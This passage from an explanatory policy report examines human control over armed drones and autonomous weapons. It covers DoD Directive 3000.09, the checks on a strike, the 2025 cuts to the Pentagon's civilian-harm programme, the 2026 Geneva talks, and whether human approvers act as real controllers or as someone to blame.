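Critics therefore expect the pilot to become a bystander who approves what the aircraft propose and takes the blame when they are wrong. That overstates what has happened in tests so far, in which operators gave the aircraft tasks and authorised the one missile, but it becomes more plausible as each person directs more aircraft. An operator considering a single proposed strike has time to compare the video with the intelligence and ask for another pass. If four aircraft propose strikes within two minutes,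 the operator has 30 seconds for each and may know little about how any of them reached its proposal.

Both descriptions could fit one person on the same night. The operator might really command for hours, choosing where the aircraft search and when they come home, and then have too little time to judge a target properly. Military planners could reduce the risk by changing the ratio during a mission, with one operator for several aircraft in transit and a full crew for any aircraft about to strike. This would save fewer people than the headline ratio suggests, because the extra crews would have to be on shift before anyone knew which aircraft would need them.

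The Air Force could test this before it decides how many operators to train. In a simulator, it could give each operator one, two or four aircraft for a full shift and show children near a possible target. Operators with several aircraft would also see a second possible target from another aircraft at the same moment. The Air Force could then record how often operators noticed the children and what the other aircraft did in the meantime.

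## The rules on human judgment, and who can stop a strike

The Pentagon's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war.

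The directive does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms agreements, pointed out that the 2023 version again did not explain the phrase. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the update "a clarification, not a major change". The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase has been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations.

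The vagueness has a practical reason. A crew whose drone is circling a house may have hours to decide, while a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds, and one fixed amount of judgment would not suit both. The drawback is that the Pentagon decides for itself how much judgment is enough.

The 2023 wording still seems to apply. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July 2026 that its definitions should be updated because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that same month that a Senate panel had approved new rules, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

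### What counts as autonomous

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The table applies these definitions to some typical cases.

| Weapon | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed Global Hawk | Outside the directive | The directive leaves out unarmed aircraft |
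| Reaper whose software marks a truck, which the crew then decides to strike | Semi-autonomous at most | A person selects the target |
| Small drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | The software only guides the drone to the chosen target |
| Drone sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model in an area | Autonomous; needs senior review | A model of tank is a general class, so nobody has selected a particular target |
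| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous; exempt from senior review | It defends people on board against an attack too fast or too large to handle by hand |

The Reaper does not count as an autonomous weapon, even when software does most of the searching. The directive lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over selecting the target. The directive does not cover a Reaper's laser-guided missiles at all, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives laser-guided ones as an example. It may not cover targeting software such as the Maven Smart System either, because it applies only to weapons.

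Suppose software flags 40 trucks and an analyst accepts the top one after half a minute. If a crew then strikes it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the software instead fired at the top truck unless the analyst stopped it, the weapon would be autonomous, even if the analyst spent the same half minute looking at the same picture. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one person may approve. It does call for displays that trained operators can readily understand and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

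Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval before formal development from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review comes before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or else stop or ask for more instructions. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. That could matter for collaborative combat aircraft if they ever select targets themselves, because the Air Force wants to replace their software quickly.

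Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences for bases and crewed vehicles are exempt from the senior review. So are weapons that apply non-lethal force, such as jamming, to equipment, and supervised systems that defend drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The Pentagon could therefore give a Reaper a supervised automatic defence against missiles without this review.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

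### The checks on an ordinary drone strike

A Reaper strike does not go through the senior review, so civilians depend on older checks that also apply to crewed aircraft. Moving the pilot to the ground has changed each of these checks.

Rules of engagement are orders on when and against whom a force may shoot, and they are often stricter than the law. A remote crew should find them easier to follow because nobody is shooting at it. It never has to fire to save itself, and it can take time to look up a rule or ask about one. At Uruzgan that advantage largely disappeared because the crew was helping soldiers who believed they were about to come under attack.

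Hours of video help a remote crew make a positive identification, but the crew often relies on someone else's report to be certain. The terms for levels of certainty were a problem in 2010, when the Uruzgan crew argued over the word "possible", and they still are. A 2022 Pentagon plan told the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officer, to standardise them. The Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), concluded that the Joint Staff's work on this might not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed that conclusion. The watchdog also found that regional commands still needed common standards for positive identification.

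Before a planned strike, staff also estimate how many civilians it is likely to hurt. They work out how far the blast and fragments will reach, look for homes and people within that area, and change the weapon, its fuse or the time of the attack if the expected harm is too high. A drone helps because its crew can wait for a street to empty and look again just before firing. But the estimate includes only people someone knows about, and cameras can't see through roofs. In Kabul the strike cell had only about two minutes for this check.

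Legal advice has probably gained the most from drones. A lawyer cannot fly with a fighter pilot, but a lawyer in an operations centre can watch a drone's video and object before anyone fires, as one did in Kandahar in 2010. This works only if the lawyer has the right facts and the commander wants candid advice. The Intercept (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Pentagon fired the military's top lawyers, who advise leaders on the law of armed conflict. Other lawyers still advise on strikes, but the firings give them a reason to be careful about objecting.

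Live video lets the commander approving a strike judge the scene directly instead of trusting a pilot's description. But it also lets other senior officers watch and press for action, as one did before the Uruzgan strike. In 2025 Hegseth allowed commanders to approve strikes without higher authorisation, according to the Daily Herald, removing layers of review that some military leaders had found slow. This saves time, but it also removes reviewers who had not spent the day working from the unit's assumptions about the target.

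The crew is the last check on a strike. American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. Refusing is easier in a ground station than in a cockpit under fire, because the crew is safe, can call in a supervisor, and has a recording of what everyone said. But the duty to refuse applies only when the order is plainly illegal to the person who receives it. This covers an order to shoot prisoners, but not an order to hit a car that headquarters believes contains a bomb, even if the car turns out to contain water. A remote crew relies on other people to tell it what is in the car, so it will seldom have grounds to invoke the duty. A pilot who has doubts can still decline to fire without deciding that the order is illegal, and that freedom is more useful in cases like Kabul.

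These checks involve many people, which can make a strike look safer than it is. Suppose five people review a wrong target and each would catch the error half the time. If they work from separate evidence, all five miss it in only one case in 32. If they rely on the same mistaken description, they tend to miss it together, and up to half of the wrong targets get through, as with a single reviewer. If each person looks less carefully because four others are checking, and so catches only 20% of errors, about a third of the wrong targets get through even with separate evidence (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

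### The civilian-harm plan of 2022

According to Just Security, the Pentagon tried to strengthen several of these checks after press reports of mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and demands for reform. In August 2022 it published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. The inspector general's report says that, among the early results, the Army had reopened a school for red teams, the kind of dissenters recommended after the Kabul strike. The Joint Special Operations Command had written its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had also begun teaching a basic course.

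The plan had problems before it was cut. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, but many offices had trouble hiring qualified people. The committee in charge did not say who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began.

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that in early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut 65% of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington or close the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, which kept the most staff, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth made deeper cuts than most of the commanders had accepted.

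| | Early 2025 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian-harm staff across the department | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Database of civilian harm | Due in October 2025 | No funding |

The figures for the center come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The article also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said the command's earlier team had ten people, not 16.

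In May 2026 the inspector general reported that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives and might be breaking its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. That month, Cooper said there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in the Iran war. Defense officials told The Intercept that the center's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

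Software has taken over some of the work. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97%, according to The Intercept. A defence official said that a related tool, built with help from Maven, gave civilians a better layer of protection. The 97% figure does not measure whether the assessments were right, and the staff cuts removed many of the specialists who could have checked them.

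Supporters of the cuts argued that restrictive rules made the military less lethal, and the Army's leadership maintained that the programme duplicated other work. The commanders' response is hard to dismiss, because they are the people whom lighter rules should help. It is much harder to show how many lives the programme saved, because the center was only just becoming fully operational when it lost its staff. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by its operations in 2025, excluding strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Two strikes in Yemen caused most of those deaths, so the yearly total is weak evidence of the effect of staffing.

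The programme may partly return. In April 2026 the under secretary for policy proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and the same commanders supported the idea. But *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States sent no delegation in September when a group it had helped found met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians.

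### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported halfway through the conference that 98 countries favoured binding rules.

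The conference did not agree to negotiate binding rules. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal changed during the week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on the final Saturday, diplomats were considering a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

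The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Since that decision also needs consensus, Russia or the United States could block it again.

Governments have already agreed on some language about automation bias outside the convention. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, asks governments to train people who use or approve military AI to reduce the risk of this bias. The declaration is not binding, but it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably leave out software like Maven.

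Britain's rule is close to the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. Britain has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, a commitment the American directive does not make. The American directive goes further on procedure by naming the officials who must approve a weapon and listing what they must check. A British drone whose crew selects each target would easily satisfy both rules.

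### Control, or someone to blame?

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. They object to the American test because a government can call almost any arrangement "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the United States missed a chance to clear up this ambiguity when it revised its directive, and that the revision made it easier for the country to keep developing autonomous weapons.

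Governments that prefer national rules answer that "meaningful" is no clearer than "appropriate". They also argue that the law of war already prohibits attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, and that a badly written ban could outlaw useful defences or more accurate missiles. A ban would also be hard to enforce because two drones can look identical when only one has software that lets it choose targets, so inspectors could not count autonomous weapons as they count nuclear missile silos.

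In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting others by the type of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack. Commanders can check these limits, so the proposal is a good answer to concerns about vagueness. The American directive already includes some of them and makes exceptions for defensive systems, so a treaty could do the same.

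Officials stopped most of the work on the civilian-harm plan within months, while the law behind it still stood, which also weakens the case for relying on national policy. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but five European countries left the one banning anti-personnel mines in 2025 and 2026, and the United States and Russia never joined it. Løvold thinks supporters will now have to pursue rules outside the convention, as opponents of mines did in the 1990s. Those rules could influence countries that don't join them, but would not bind those countries.

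A different criticism applies to both phrases. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over the outcome, and the designers and the organisation escape it. An analyst who approves dozens of targets an hour could be in this position, with their name on every decision but perhaps no time to check whether a target is really a school.

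The Reaper crashes fit Elish's idea better than the strikes do. In the Syracuse crash, investigators gave the pilot's mistake more weight than the console's design. After the Uruzgan strike, the reprimands reached battalion and brigade leaders, and after the Kabul strike there were none. Because so many people are involved in a strike, blame may be more likely to fall on no one than on the operator.

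Defenders of human approval can also point out that people in the chain sometimes have real influence, as the lawyer in Kandahar did. Because this check occasionally works, it would be better to find out when it does than to remove these people because others approve too quickly.

The American directive already contains a way to do this. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, reviewing officials must verify that its displays, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. They could ask for the share of planted errors that operators catch at wartime speed. But this review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which include drones whose crews approve targets found by software. To cover most of the strikes that people now approve, the Pentagon would have to extend the requirement to those weapons and to the software that proposes their targets.
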